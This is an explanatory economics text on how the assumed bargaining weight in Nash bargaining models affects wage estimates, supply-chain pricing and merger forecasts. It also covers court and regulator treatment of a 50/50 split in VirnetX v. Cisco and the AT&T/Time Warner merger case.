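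### Why a rent-sharing elasticity is not a weight

Many studies of how firms' success affects their workers' pay have been done, and they usually report a rent-sharing elasticity, the percentage rise in wages when a firm's profit, revenue or output per worker rises by 1%. Mengano lists estimates of 0.06 to 0.47 for the United States, 0.07 for Italy, 0.09 for Denmark and 0.05 for Portugal. Two studies of French manufacturing found 0.06 and 0.12, well below his bargaining weight of 0.25.

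These figures need not conflict. Suppose a worker with a weight of 0.20 produces 100, and output then rises to 110 at this firm alone. The wage rises by 2 whatever the disagreement payoff is, but the elasticity depends on that payoff and on how the researcher measures the firm's success:

| Disagreement payoff | Wage before and after | Elasticity with respect to output | Elasticity with respect to profit |
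|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 and 86 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 52 and 54 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

To convert an elasticity into a weight, an analyst needs to know the wage, the measure of success and whether the workers' alternatives changed. The alternatives matter when productivity rises across the whole economy. In Hagedorn and Manovskii's calibration, a rise of 1 in a single firm's productivity raises its wage by only 0.05. If every firm's productivity rises by 1, firms compete harder for workers and the wage rises by about 0.5. Treating that 0.5 as the weight would overestimate it about tenfold.

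Differences between workers can also distort the elasticity. A firm whose workers are more skilled may have both higher pay and higher output per worker without sharing any profit. Mengano notes that recent studies, which follow the same firms over time, find lower elasticities than older studies that compared different firms. He attributes the difference partly to unmeasured skill in the older studies, but also to measurement error and to firms protecting their workers' pay from temporary changes.

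Even a long record of one worker's wages may not be enough to separate the weight from the volatility of productivity. *Wage Dispersion, On-the-Job Search, and Stochastic Match Productivity* (2025) uses a wage model by Buhai and Teulings in which the weight appears only multiplied by that volatility. If the product is 0.05, the weight could be 0.50 with a volatility of 0.10, or 0.25 with a volatility of 0.20.

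### Competing offers and minimum wages

Employed people can also get offers from other firms. Cahuc, Postel-Vinay and Robin (2006) estimated a model that includes this competition between firms, and found that the competition explains much of what would be attributed to workers' bargaining weight in a simpler model.

Suppose a worker produces 100 at their current firm and would produce 90 at a rival that wants to hire them. Leaving aside any later offers, the rival would pay up to 90, so the worker's disagreement payoff is 90. With a weight of 0.20, the wage is 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 92. An analyst who doesn't know about the rival and sets the disagreement payoff to 40 will calculate a weight of (92 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 0.87. The error in the previous section went the other way, because overlooking an unused supplier made the seller's weight look too small.

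Flinn (2006) used a different source of information, minimum wages, in a bargaining model. Suppose workers' disagreement payoff is 8 an hour and the minimum wage is 10. An employer will hire anyone who produces at least 10 an hour, but has to raise the pay of those who would otherwise bargain for less. Workers who produce between 10 and 12 earn exactly the minimum if their weight is 0.50, and the range widens to between 10 and 16 if it is 0.25. A lower weight therefore puts more people at the minimum wage, but to infer the weight from their number, an analyst also has to know how productivity varies among workers. The minimum can also change the disagreement payoff by affecting how easily people find jobs and what they earn in them.

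### Wages and unemployment benefits

Changes in unemployment benefits test the other half of the wage rule. Suppose benefits rise by $1 for one group of workers, and the rate at which they find jobs stays the same. Their wages should rise by

(1 − β)(r + s)/(r + s + βλ)

dollars. With the quarterly US rates above, this is 59 cents at a weight of 0.05, 23 cents at 0.20 and 3 cents at 0.72. The effect is small at a high weight because an unemployed person's prospects then depend mainly on the wage in the next job. If people find jobs more slowly, they expect to collect benefits for longer, and the predicted effects are larger.

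Jäger and co-authors (2020) found that wages in Austria hardly responded to benefit reforms, which taken alone suggests a high weight. But with a high weight, wages should also rise strongly when a worker's own firm becomes more productive, and most rent-sharing studies find only a weak response. As in the £10 bargaining experiment, wages seem to respond too little to both sides' circumstances for any single weight to fit.

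The assumption that a failed negotiation leaves the worker unemployed is more likely at fault. People who already have a job may be able to hold out for better pay without leaving. Ljungqvist and Sargent discuss a model by Hall and Milgrom in which the parties threaten to delay an agreement rather than separate, so the wage depends partly on how much delay costs the firm.

Strikes can make the disagreement payoffs very different from those in a search model. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns* (2025), a study of India's car industry, assumes that if talks with permanent workers fail, a strike shuts the plant and both sides get nothing. The worker's weight is then the wage as a share of output.

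## How much does the choice of weight change a model's predictions?

Replacing a weight of 0.72 with one of 0.05 barely changed the swings in unemployment that the job-search model predicts. In other models, a much smaller change in the weight can turn a predicted benefit into a predicted harm. The weight's effect on predictions depends mostly on what the parties can put in their contract and which decisions they make before they bargain.

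### When the weight changes only who gets what

Suppose a supplier makes a product for 20 a unit and sells it through one retailer, which has no other costs. Customers buy 100 − p units at a shop price of p. Both firms know all this, and their contract can include a lump-sum payment as well as a price per unit. Their joint profit, (p − 20)(100 − p), is largest at a shop price of 60, where they sell 40 units and make 1,600.

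The firms choose a shop price of 60 whatever their weights. At a price of 70 they would together make only 1,500, so either firm could propose 60 and a payment that left each 50 better off. The weight determines only how they divide the 1,600 they make together at 60. The supplier gets 800 if its weight is 0.5 and 320 if it is 0.2. As in the earlier example with a fixed fee, a wholesale price equal to the supplier's cost is enough to make the retailer choose the best shop price.

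Lee and colleagues derive this neutrality result from the Nash product. Let g₁ and g₂ be the supplier's and the retailer's gains over disagreement. Let y be any other term of the contract, and let π₁′ and π₂′ be the effects of a small increase in y on the two firms' profits before the lump-sum payment. At the best payment and the best y,

β/g₁ = (1 − β)/g₂ and βπ₁′/g₁ + (1 − β)π₂′/g₂ = 0.

The two fractions are equal by the first equation, so they cancel out of the second and leave π₁′ + π₂′ = 0. This is the condition for the largest joint profit, and β does not appear in it.

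An analyst can therefore predict sales or shop prices in such a market using any weight. A tax of 10 a unit, for example, would raise the shop price from 60 to 65 whether the supplier's weight is 0.2 or 0.8. The analyst needs the right weight only to predict how the firms share the cost of the tax.

The result requires a lump-sum payment, and both firms must know each other's payoffs. When costs and values are private, the weight can affect which deals fail, as Loertscher and Marx showed. The result also covers only the decisions that the firms make in the contract or after signing it.

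### Double mark-ups

Now suppose the contract can contain only a wholesale price, w. The firms negotiate it at the same time as the retailer sets the shop price, so each decision takes the other as given. The retailer maximises (p − w)(100 − p), which gives p = (100 + w)/2. The negotiators treat p as fixed, so they divide p − 20 on each unit and agree on w = 20 + β(p − 20). Solving the two equations gives

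p = (120 − 20β)/(2 − β).

| Supplier's weight | Wholesale price | Shop price | Units sold | Joint profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 28.89 | 64.44 | 35.6 | 1,580 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 46.67 | 73.33 | 26.7 | 1,422 | 711 |
| 0.8 | 73.33 | 86.67 | 13.3 | 889 | 711 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop price is above 60 at every weight except zero because both firms add a margin. When the retailer raises its price, it ignores the profit that the supplier loses on the lost sales. Economists call this double marginalisation. A larger weight for the supplier makes it worse, so the weight now affects shoppers too. Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the shop price by 12% and raises sales by a third.

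The bottom rows of the table show a weakness of the model. A supplier with a weight of 0.8 earns no more than one with a weight of 0.5, and a supplier with all the weight sells nothing. A supplier that could dictate the wholesale price and foresaw the effect on sales would charge 60 and earn 800. The model produces that price when the supplier's weight is two-thirds, and raising the weight further reduces its profit.

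If the retailer sets its price after the talks, the negotiators take lost sales into account. The wholesale price is then 20 + 40β and the shop price is 60 + 20β. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the shop price by 12, compared with 22 when the firms set both prices at once. Assuming that the prices are set simultaneously simplifies the calculations but makes the predictions more sensitive to the weight.

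Rogerson (2020), in *Comment on the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission*, defends the simultaneous version. He argues that negotiators may not work out how a wholesale price will affect shop prices, especially if the product is a small part of what the retailer sells, and that shop prices may respond too slowly to matter much in the talks. These arguments are reasonable for a single channel in a large television package but weaker for a product that makes up most of the shop price, as in the example above.

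### Investment before bargaining

Even with a lump-sum payment, the weight still matters if one party has to make an important decision before the talks. Suppose a seller can improve a machine before meeting the buyer. An improvement of size x costs the seller x²/2 and adds 10x to the surplus. The seller cannot recover this cost if the talks fail, and so bears all of it but gets only a fraction β of the added surplus.

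The seller chooses x to maximise 10βx − x²/2, which gives x = 10β. The two parties together would do best with x = 10.

| Seller's weight | Investment, x | Added surplus | Cost | Net gain | Seller's part | Buyer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 80 | 32 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

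Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the seller's true weight is 0.8, a model that sets it to one-half underestimates the net gain by 22%. The model is also wrong about the buyer's interests. The buyer would gain more with equal weights than with most of the weight, because a seller who expects a small share barely invests. The buyer gains 16 whether the seller's weight is 0.2 or 0.8.

A larger weight for the seller doesn't always increase the total. Suppose the buyer can make a similar investment, with the same cost and benefit, and so chooses 10(1 − β). The combined net gain is then 75 at equal weights but only 66 if the seller's weight is 0.8, because the buyer's smaller investment lowers the gain by more than the seller's larger one raises it. A modeller therefore has to know who invests to tell whether using one-half makes the predicted total too high or too low.

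If the two parties could agree on the investment before the seller made it, the weight would no longer affect its size. They would choose x = 10 and use a payment to divide the net gain of 50. This is the neutrality result again, which fails in the original example only because the seller invests before there is a contract.

### Mergers between suppliers and distributors

The weight also determines how much a negotiated payment changes when one side's alternative improves. Suppose a company that makes television channels merges with a cable company but still sells the channels to rival cable companies. If talks with a rival fail, some of the rival's customers will leave, and some of those will switch to the merged firm's cable service. Before the merger, the channel owner gained nothing from these customers, but now the profit from them is part of its disagreement payoff.

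An extra dollar in the supplier's disagreement payoff raises the payment by a dollar directly, but it also shrinks the surplus by a dollar, which lowers the supplier's share by β dollars. The negotiated payment therefore rises by 1 − β dollars, which is 50 cents if the weight is one-half, 20 cents if it is 0.8, and nothing if it is 1.

A stronger supplier gains less from a better alternative. Rogerson explains that a supplier's disagreement payoff is irrelevant when it has all the bargaining power. Such a supplier already charges the most the buyer would pay, so a better alternative can't raise the price further. A supplier with a smaller weight leaves some of the surplus with the buyer, and a better alternative lets it take part of that.

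Shapiro (2019), in *Testing Vertical Mergers for Input Foreclosure*, describes the same change as an increase in cost. Each sale to a rival makes the rival a stronger competitor, so the merged firm loses some profit at its own distributor. A supplier with all the bargaining weight already charges the buyer's full value, so the extra cost does not change its price.

Rogerson uses public figures to reconstruct the US Federal Communications Commission's calculation for the merger of Comcast, a cable company, with the channel owner NBC Universal. If a rival lost the NBC Universal cable channels, about 5% of its subscribers would leave, and 13% of those would switch to Comcast. Comcast earned about $43 a month on each video subscriber. Supplying the channels to a rival would therefore cost the merged firm 0.05 × 0.13 × $43, or 28 cents, per rival subscriber per month. Rogerson reports the result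 for equal weights, a rise of 14 cents in a monthly fee of about $1.56. The same inputs give these results at other weights:

| Supplier's weight | Rise in monthly fee per subscriber | Rise as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 cents | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14 cents | 9% |
| 0.8 | 6 cents | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row depends on fees and subscription prices being set at the same time. If the firms agree on fees before distributors set their subscription prices, a supplier with all the bargaining weight may still want to charge a rival more after the merger, because a higher fee raises the rival's subscription price and sends some of the rival's customers to the merged firm's own service. Rogerson's formula leaves this effect out.

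The weight doesn't affect whether the merged firm stops supplying a rival altogether. In Rogerson's model, it stops if the added cost raises the total cost of supplying the rival above the rival's benefit from the channels, because there is then no surplus to divide.

These mergers can also lower prices, because the merged firm no longer adds two margins to its own sales. Shapiro measures the saving by multiplying the supplier's margin by the share of the distributor's new customers who were not already getting the product through a rival. If the margin is $6 and the share is 20%, the saving is $1.20 per subscriber per month, the figure he calculated for AT&T's merger with Time Warner.

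This saving also depends on the weight. In the double mark-up example, a merger would reduce the shop price to 60, a fall of 13.33 if the supplier's weight is 0.5 but only 4.44 if it is 0.2. A smaller supplier weight therefore makes the merger look worse, because rivals' costs rise more and the merged firm's own price falls less. An analyst who sets the supplier's weight too high will underestimate the harm and overestimate the benefit, so the two errors do not offset each other.

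### Refitting the model

The comparisons so far change only the weight and hold costs and demand fixed. In applied work, the modeller often chooses a weight and then adjusts the unknown costs or demand until the model matches the observed prices, so a different weight leads to different estimates of costs or demand.

In the machine trade with a true weight of 0.3, an analyst who assumed one-half could match the price of 58 by inferring a cost of 16 instead of 40. The table compares that refitted model with one that keeps the true cost:

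| | Price now | Buyer's value rises by 20 | Seller's cost rises by 10 | Value and cost both rise by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight of 0.3, cost of 40 | 58 | 64 | 65 | 68 |
| Weight of 0.5, cost of 40 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Weight of 0.5, refitted cost of 16 | 58 | 68 | 63 | 68 |

Refitting corrects the model's prediction of the current price but not of how the price responds to changes. When the buyer's value rises by 20, the price actually rises by 6, but both models with a weight of one-half predict a rise of 10. They would predict the same rise if the analyst knew the cost and inferred a value of 76 instead.

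The refitted model does predict the last column correctly, because when value and cost rise by the same amount, the price rises by that amount at any weight. Lee and colleagues make a related point about models that differ in when firms set their prices. These models may need different parameters to fit the same data, yet they can still predict the same effect of a merger or a policy. The analyst has to check this for each prediction, since a good fit to current prices doesn't guarantee it.

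Refitting can even make a prediction worse. In the earlier example with a supplier cost of 20 and simultaneous prices, if the supplier's true weight is 0.3, the wholesale price is 34.12 and the shop price is 67.06. An analyst who sees both prices and assumes equal weights will infer that the supplier's cost is only 1.18. If the two firms merge, the shop price will fall by 7.06, to 60, but the analyst will predict a fall of 16.47.

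An analyst who knew the true cost but used the wrong weight would have predicted a fall of 13.33, which is closer. The refitted model's prediction is further off because almost all of the wholesale price in that model is the supplier's margin, which the merger removes.

### Mergers between competing sellers

Panhans and Taragin (2022), in *Consequences of Model Choice in Predicting Horizontal Merger Effects*, measured how much refitting matters by simulating about 450,000 markets and predicting the harm to buyers when two competing sellers merge. They compared a model in which sellers dictate their prices, so that their weight is 1, with models in which buyers have some of the weight. They made this comparison once with the same demand in every model and once with demand refitted to match a known profit margin.

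| | Median harm with equal weights, compared with sellers who dictate prices |
|---|---|
| Same demand, costs refitted | 46% lower |
| Cost known, demand refitted | 25% higher |

The same change in the weight reduces the predicted harm from a merger in one case and increases it in the other. If demand stays the same, buyers who can bargain keep prices closer to cost, so a merger gives the sellers less extra profit. If buyers have all the weight, the merger has no effect on prices.

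If the analyst instead knows the seller's margin, a smaller weight for the seller accounts for less of that margin. The model can then match the margin only if buyers are less sensitive to price, which means they have poorer alternatives. As a result, it predicts more harm from a merger that removes one of those alternatives.

Panhans and Taragin apply both methods to the 2012 merger of Bazaarvoice and PowerReviews, which sold software for customer ratings and reviews. Bazaarvoice had a 40% share and a 34% margin. Suppose an analyst finds the demand that would produce this margin if sellers alone set prices, and then changes the weights to one-half. Under Panhans and Taragin's pricing formula, the same demand implies a margin of only 15%. To get back to 34%, the analyst has to assume that buyers are less than half as sensitive to price.

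Panhans and Taragin assumed the weight because their one observed margin could not determine both the weight and demand. Equal weights roughly halved the predicted harm from this merger when demand was held fixed, but when demand was refitted, they made the harm slightly larger than in the model where sellers dictate prices. A claim that the harm "falls by half at equal weights" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the analyst held fixed.

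### How far merger forecasts move

*Beyond “Horizontal” and “Vertical”* (Loudermilk, Sheu and Taragin, 2023) simulated mergers among wholesalers and retailers, varying the wholesalers' bargaining weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Contracts contained only a wholesale price, and the firms set wholesale and shop prices simultaneously. The table gives the median effect on consumers at each end of that range, as a percentage of what they spent before the merger. An integrated firm owns both a wholesaler and a retailer.

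| Merger | Wholesalers strongest | Retailers strongest |
|---|---|---|
| A wholesaler and a retailer | 24% gain | 7% loss |
| A wholesaler and an integrated firm | 21% gain | 8% loss |
| Two retailers, neither integrated | 1% loss | 19% loss |
| A retailer and an integrated firm | 28% gain | 24% loss |
| Two integrated firms | About zero | 26% loss |

When wholesalers are strong, they charge high prices before merging with a retailer, so the merger removes a large double mark-up. When retailers are strong, wholesale prices are already close to cost and there is little to remove. For a merger of one wholesaler and one retailer, the effect on consumers is about zero when the wholesalers' weight is between 0.4 and 0.5. An equal split is therefore close to the point where the predicted benefit becomes a harm, and an analyst who assumes it could reach the wrong conclusion because of a modest error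 in the weight.

That turning point differs between types of merger. When two integrated firms merge, Loudermilk and colleagues find that consumers usually lose unless wholesalers have about four times the retailers' bargaining power, a weight of roughly 0.8. Because 0.8 is far from one-half, a prediction of harm that assumes a weight of one-half is much safer for these mergers.

These percentages come from simulated markets, not actual mergers. Loudermilk and colleagues merged the largest firms in each market and dropped mergers that would have been unprofitable. The results also come from the kind of model in which the weight matters most.

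*Vertical Integration in a Sequential Model of a Supply Chain with Bargaining* (Panhans, 2024) shows that the weight's effect depends heavily on that choice of model. It examines a merger between one of two wholesalers and one of two retailers, and varies the weight under three sets of assumptions. When firms set wholesale and shop prices simultaneously, the weight is a main determinant of the merger's effect on consumers. When retailers set their prices after negotiations, the weight matters much less, and consumers benefit least when the weights are nearly equal. When the contract can also include a lump-sum payment, the weight has no effect.

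Panhans then fitted all three models to the same market, with a shop price of 10, a wholesale price of 4 and a market share of 20% for each of four products. He used equal weights in every model:

| Assumptions | Change in consumers' gain from buying |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous prices | +10.5% |
| Shop prices set after the talks | +2.2% |
| Shop prices set after the talks, with a lump-sum payment | −6.7% |

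The lump-sum payment changes the sign because it leaves less of a double mark-up for a merger to remove. The merged firm can still demand more from the rival retailer, and in this model it raises the wholesale price the rival pays from 4 to 5. That raises shop prices, even though the weight has no effect on them.

Each pair chooses the wholesale price that is best for the pair. In Panhans's model, this price stays above cost because every retailer can see the contracts, and a high wholesale price for one encourages the others to raise their shop prices. Prices can therefore be higher than they would be if all the firms acted together, even when the neutrality result holds.

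The third model predicts the same loss of 6.7% at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing the assumptions about contracts and timing, with the weight still at one-half, would turn that loss into a gain of 10.5%, so the identical results across weights are not strong evidence of harm.

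## How have courts and regulators treated an assumed equal split?

Anyone who infringes a US patent owes the patent holder at least a "reasonable royalty". Courts usually calculate it by asking what the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated a licence just before the infringement began. Several experts have used the Nash solution to argue that the patent holder should get half of the profits, so the assumed weight directly determined the royalty they proposed. In merger cases, economists have also assumed an equal split to predict prices.

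### VirnetX v. Cisco

VirnetX, a software and patent-licensing company, accused Apple of infringing its patents on secure internet connections. The dispute concerned FaceTime, Apple's video-calling feature, and VPN On Demand, which sets up private connections automatically. (Cisco was another defendant.) VirnetX's expert, Roy Weinstein, offered the jury three estimates:

| Method | Damages |
|---|---|
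| 1% of the lowest price of each device, for both features | $708 million |
| 45% of the profit from adding a front-facing camera, for FaceTime | $588 million |
| 45% of the profit on the 18% of sales that a survey attributed to FaceTime | $606 million |

For the second and third estimates, Weinstein started from an equal split and cited Nash. He then lowered VirnetX's share from 50% to 45% because Apple would have had more bargaining power in 2009, the year of the imagined negotiation. The camera estimate implies a total profit of about $1.31 billion, so this adjustment reduced the claim by about $65 million. In 2012 the jury awarded $368 million.

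The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, set the award aside in *Virnetx, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc*. Prost (2014) explained in the court's opinion that Nash's theorem proves an equal split only under certain premises. An expert who relies on the theorem therefore has to show separately that the real negotiation meets those premises, and Weinstein had not done so. The court's reasoning matches the theory, since Nash's symmetry axiom assumes that nothing in the problem favours either side.

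Prost compared the equal split to the "25 percent rule", which the same court had rejected in 2011 in *Uniloc v. Microsoft*. Under that rule, experts began by giving the patent holder a quarter of the profits from the infringing product, then moved the figure up or down. They used the same starting point for every industry, technology and pair of companies.

The 25 percent rule had some support from surveys, which had found that 25% was a common starting point in licence negotiations and close to a common result. The court still required evidence about the particular case. An average bargaining weight can mislead when weights differ widely between pairs of firms, as they did for German coffee.

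Weinstein's change to 45% did not make his estimates acceptable. He said he had considered other splits, but gave no reason for choosing a reduction of that size. Prost added that even a careful adjustment might not be enough, because an unjustified 50/50 split gives "a baseline from which juries might hesitate to stray".

The court saw one improvement over the 25 percent rule, which was that Weinstein tried to divide only the extra profit from using the patents rather than all the profit from the product. Apple argued that he had failed to isolate that extra profit, but the court did not need to decide whether he had. Measuring the extra profit correctly can matter as much as choosing the split. Suppose a feature adds $10 to the profit on each phone, but the phone maker could have designed a legal substitute for $4 a phone. A licence then saves the phone maker only $4, and an equal split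 gives the patent holder $2 instead of $5.

### What counts as proof

Before 2014, trial judges had ruled both ways on the Nash solution. The Federal Circuit did not ban it, but Prost sided with the judges who had excluded it when the expert had not shown that its premises applied. In *Oracle v. Google* (2011), for example, the judge objected to hiding a 50% assumption behind "an impenetrable façade of mathematics". Judges admitted the method in *Gen-Probe v. Becton Dickinson* (2012), where the expert had tied the calculation to competition in the market and to Gen-Probe's policy of exploiting its own patents, and in *Mformation v. Research in Motion* (2012), where the expert had used it only to check another method.

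The evidence for a royalty rate does not have to be precise. In VirnetX, the court rejected Weinstein's use of the whole price of an iPhone but let him keep the 1% royalty rate, which he had drawn partly from six licences. Three dated from three years after the imagined negotiation, and another worked out at only 0.24%. The court left the jury to weigh these differences because the licences covered the same or related technology.

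Judges have continued to ask for this kind of evidence. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2022) lists *Limelight v. XO* (2018) among the cases in which judges avoided the Nash solution because the parties had not applied it to the facts. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages because the licences an expert relied on did not support his claim about the royalty rate earlier licensees had accepted. That case did not involve a Nash split, but an expert who calculates a bargaining weight from past licences would face the same test and would also need to know how much profit each licence created.

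### A formula for the weight

Kryskowski and Kryskowski propose calculating the weight from the facts of each case. Each side rates its own bargaining strength and the other side's, on a scale from zero to one. The patent holder's strength, s₁, is the average of the two ratings it receives, and the licensee's strength, s₂, is the average of the other two. The patent holder's weight is then

β = 1/2 + (s₁ − s₂)/2.

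Suppose the patent holder rates its own strength at 0.9 and the licensee rates it at 0.5, so s₁ is 0.7. If the licensee rates itself at 0.6 and the patent holder rates it at 0.4, s₂ is 0.5 and the patent holder's weight is 0.6. The ratings could reflect how many other companies want a licence, how much market share the patent would bring, or how long the patent has left.

This method lets the other side see and challenge each rating, whereas Weinstein's 45% came with no comparable inputs to examine. But Kryskowski and Kryskowski concede that the ratings can be "somewhat arbitrary", and in a lawsuit each side would have a strong reason to exaggerate them. If the profit were the $1.31 billion in Weinstein's camera estimate, a patent holder that raised its own rating by 0.1 would gain about $33 million.

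Some of the suggested measures also belong in parts of the model other than the bargaining weight. If many other companies want a licence, the patent holder has a better alternative to this deal, which should raise its disagreement payoff. If the patent will soon expire, the licence creates less profit to share, but it isn't clear why the patent holder should get a smaller fraction of that profit.

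One version of the proposal uses the disagreement payoffs as the ratings. Suppose that without a deal the patent holder would earn 20% of the total profit and the licensee 40%. Equal weights would give the patent holder 20% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 40% in all. The formula lowers its weight to 0.4 and its total to 36%, so a weaker alternative reduces both the patent holder's disagreement payoff and its share of the remainder. Kryskowski and Kryskowski also warn that, with some combinations of ratings, a better alternative perversely reduces the patent holder's royalty.

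The formula also has the structure that the Federal Circuit criticised, since it starts from one-half and adjusts up or down. No evidence shows that a difference of 0.2 in average ratings should move the weight by 0.1. A court could reasonably ask whether the formula had predicted the terms of any real licence.

### Comcast and NBC Universal

Regulators have been more willing to accept a weight of one-half. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied heavily on bargaining theory when it reviewed Comcast's merger with NBC Universal, and Rogerson's reconstruction of the FCC's calculation used equal weights. An economist working for DirecTV, a rival distributor that objected to the merger, estimated the split from data instead.

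The FCC allowed the merger in 2011 but imposed conditions to protect rival distributors. The exact weight mattered less for that decision than it would for an award of damages, because at any weight below one, the merger gave NBC Universal a reason to charge rivals more.

### AT&T and Time Warner

The US Department of Justice made a similar argument in 2017, when it sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner for $85 billion. AT&T owned DirecTV by then, and Time Warner owned the Turner channels, including CNN and TNT. The government argued that the merged company would charge DirecTV's rivals more for those channels.

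In his expert report for the government, Shapiro assumed that Turner and each distributor split the gains equally. He gave three reasons: experiments often find equal division, Nash had proposed it, and Rubinstein's game predicts it for equally patient players. The first two would do little to satisfy the test in VirnetX. Experiments with small sums are weak evidence of how a television company and a distributor would divide their gains, and Nash's proposal depends on the two sides being symmetric, which an expert would need to demonstrate.

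To support his third reason, Shapiro measured the companies' patience by their cost of capital, the return they have to pay investors, and found that it implied equal or nearly equal weights. For instance, if Turner's cost were 8% and a distributor's were 9%, Turner's weight would be 0.53. This evidence supports a weight of one-half if patience is the main source of the weight. It can't rule out other sources, and Crawford and Yurukoglu's estimates for the same industry mostly lay between 0.25 and 0.75.

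Shapiro also tried weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A merged supplier passes on a fraction 1 − β of its added cost, so these weights changed the predicted increase in rivals' costs by 20% in either direction. The net effect is more sensitive, because the merger would also save AT&T money by removing a double mark-up. The government put the increase in rivals' costs at $731 million a year and the saving at $370 million. If the saving stays the same, since it depends on fees already in place, other weights give these results:

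| Turner's weight | Increase in rivals' costs | Net increase in all distributors' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $877 million | $507 million |
| 0.50 | $731 million | $361 million |
| 0.60 | $585 million | $215 million |
| 0.75 | $366 million | About zero |

A 20% change in rivals' costs therefore changes the net cost by about 40%.

Shapiro also used a model of competition between distributors to predict that the average household's bill would rise by 27 cents a month, or roughly $285 million a year in total. He testified that the annual cost to consumers could reach $571 million by 2021 (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

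### How AT&T challenged the split

AT&T's economist disputed the equal split. Carlton (2018), in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Dennis W. Carlton*, calculated that Shapiro's predicted price increase would disappear if Turner got 71% of the gains, a share within the range that Crawford and Yurukoglu had found.

Carlton's evidence for such a high share was a study that Shapiro had also used, to estimate how many customers a distributor would lose without Turner. The study concluded that the distributor was paying more for the channels than they were worth, which Carlton took as a sign that Turner was getting nearly all the gains. But if the study were right, the distributor would have done better to refuse the deal, so no weight between zero and one could explain it. The study may instead have undervalued the channels, in which case it is weak evidence about the weight.

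The split took up one paragraph of Carlton's report, and he spent much longer on the other inputs. Several of his changes were enough, each on its own, to turn the predicted price increase into a decrease:

| Assumption changed | Net effect on the average monthly bill |
|---|---|
| None (Shapiro's estimate) | 27 cents higher |
| Turner gets 71% of the gains | No change |
| A rival without Turner loses 5% of its customers instead of 9% | 1 cent lower |
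| More customers give up pay television altogether | 17 cents lower |
| Lower customer losses, more people giving up pay television, newer profit margins and existing contracts | 51 cents lower |

The weight stays at one-half in the last row. Even if both sides had agreed on an equal split, they would still have disagreed about whether the merger would raise prices.

### The ruling and the replies

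In June 2018 Judge Richard Leon refused to block the merger. He found the government's evidence on customer losses, switching to DirecTV and profit margins unreliable, and objected that the model ignored contracts that would hold Turner's fees down for several years. He compared the model to a "Rube Goldberg" device, an absurdly complicated machine, according to the Applied Antitrust course notes (2025). His doubts about the model's inputs affected the outcome more than the assumed split did.

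Leon also rejected the basic bargaining argument. Time Warner's chief executive had testified that a blackout, in which a distributor loses the channels, would be so costly to Turner that a slightly smaller loss would not change how it negotiated. If a blackout is Turner's disagreement payoff, that is true in the Nash solution only if Turner already has all the bargaining weight. It could also be true if a blackout were only an outside option.

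Distributors and channel owners often keep bargaining during a blackout. Carlton describes two Turner blackouts, at Cable One in 2013 and at DISH in 2014, that each lasted about a month. Each side's earnings during that month are part of its disagreement payoff, so Turner should get better terms if it loses less. Carlton used the same blackouts to argue that few customers leave their distributor, so the improvement would be small.

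AT&T had also offered to let an arbitrator settle disputes over Turner's fees, with the channels staying on the air at existing rates in the meantime. If that promise worked, customers would no longer switch to DirecTV when a negotiation failed. Carlton calculated that consumers would benefit overall even if the offer only halved the predicted increases in rivals' costs. The offer would reduce those increases by changing the disagreement payoffs, whatever the bargaining weight.

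Economists disagreed about the ruling. In *Two Economic Errors in the AT&T/Time Warner Decision* (2018), a note funded by a trade group for cable companies, Rogerson argued that the judge had misunderstood the economics. Ordover, Sidak and Willig, replying to another critic, cited the merger's credible savings and the judge's finding that the government's case was unpersuasive. Carlton, Israel and Shampine (2019), who had worked on the case for AT&T, warned against relying on models to predict the effects of such mergers and recommended looking at past mergers.

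Past mergers are useful evidence, but their results can be hard to interpret. Carlton found that channel fees had not risen after the Comcast merger. The FCC's conditions may have kept those fees down, so we can't infer from this result whether fees would rise after a merger without such conditions.

An appeals court upheld Leon's decision in 2019, but noted that the government does not always have to quantify the price increase to win a merger case.

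### Forecasts and damages

That point helps explain why one-half has met less resistance in merger cases than in patent cases. In VirnetX, the royalty was proportional to the weight, so a change of 0.1 would have moved Weinstein's camera estimate by about $131 million, and the jury had to choose a single sum. In a merger case, the government may only have to show that a supplier will have a reason to charge more, which is true at any weight below one. Shapiro cites, among other cases, a 2011 hospital merger that a federal court in Ohio blocked because greater bargaining leverage would lead to higher prices. A judge can reach that conclusion without deciding how the hospital and the insurer split their gains.

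Another difference is that the Federal Circuit worried an unsupported 50% split would influence a jury, whereas a judge decided the AT&T case after hearing economists from both sides.

The government needs better evidence for the bargaining weight in a merger forecast when its case relies on the net effect on consumers. Shapiro could predict higher fees for rivals with almost any split, but with his other estimates unchanged, he could predict higher bills overall only if Turner's weight was below 0.71.
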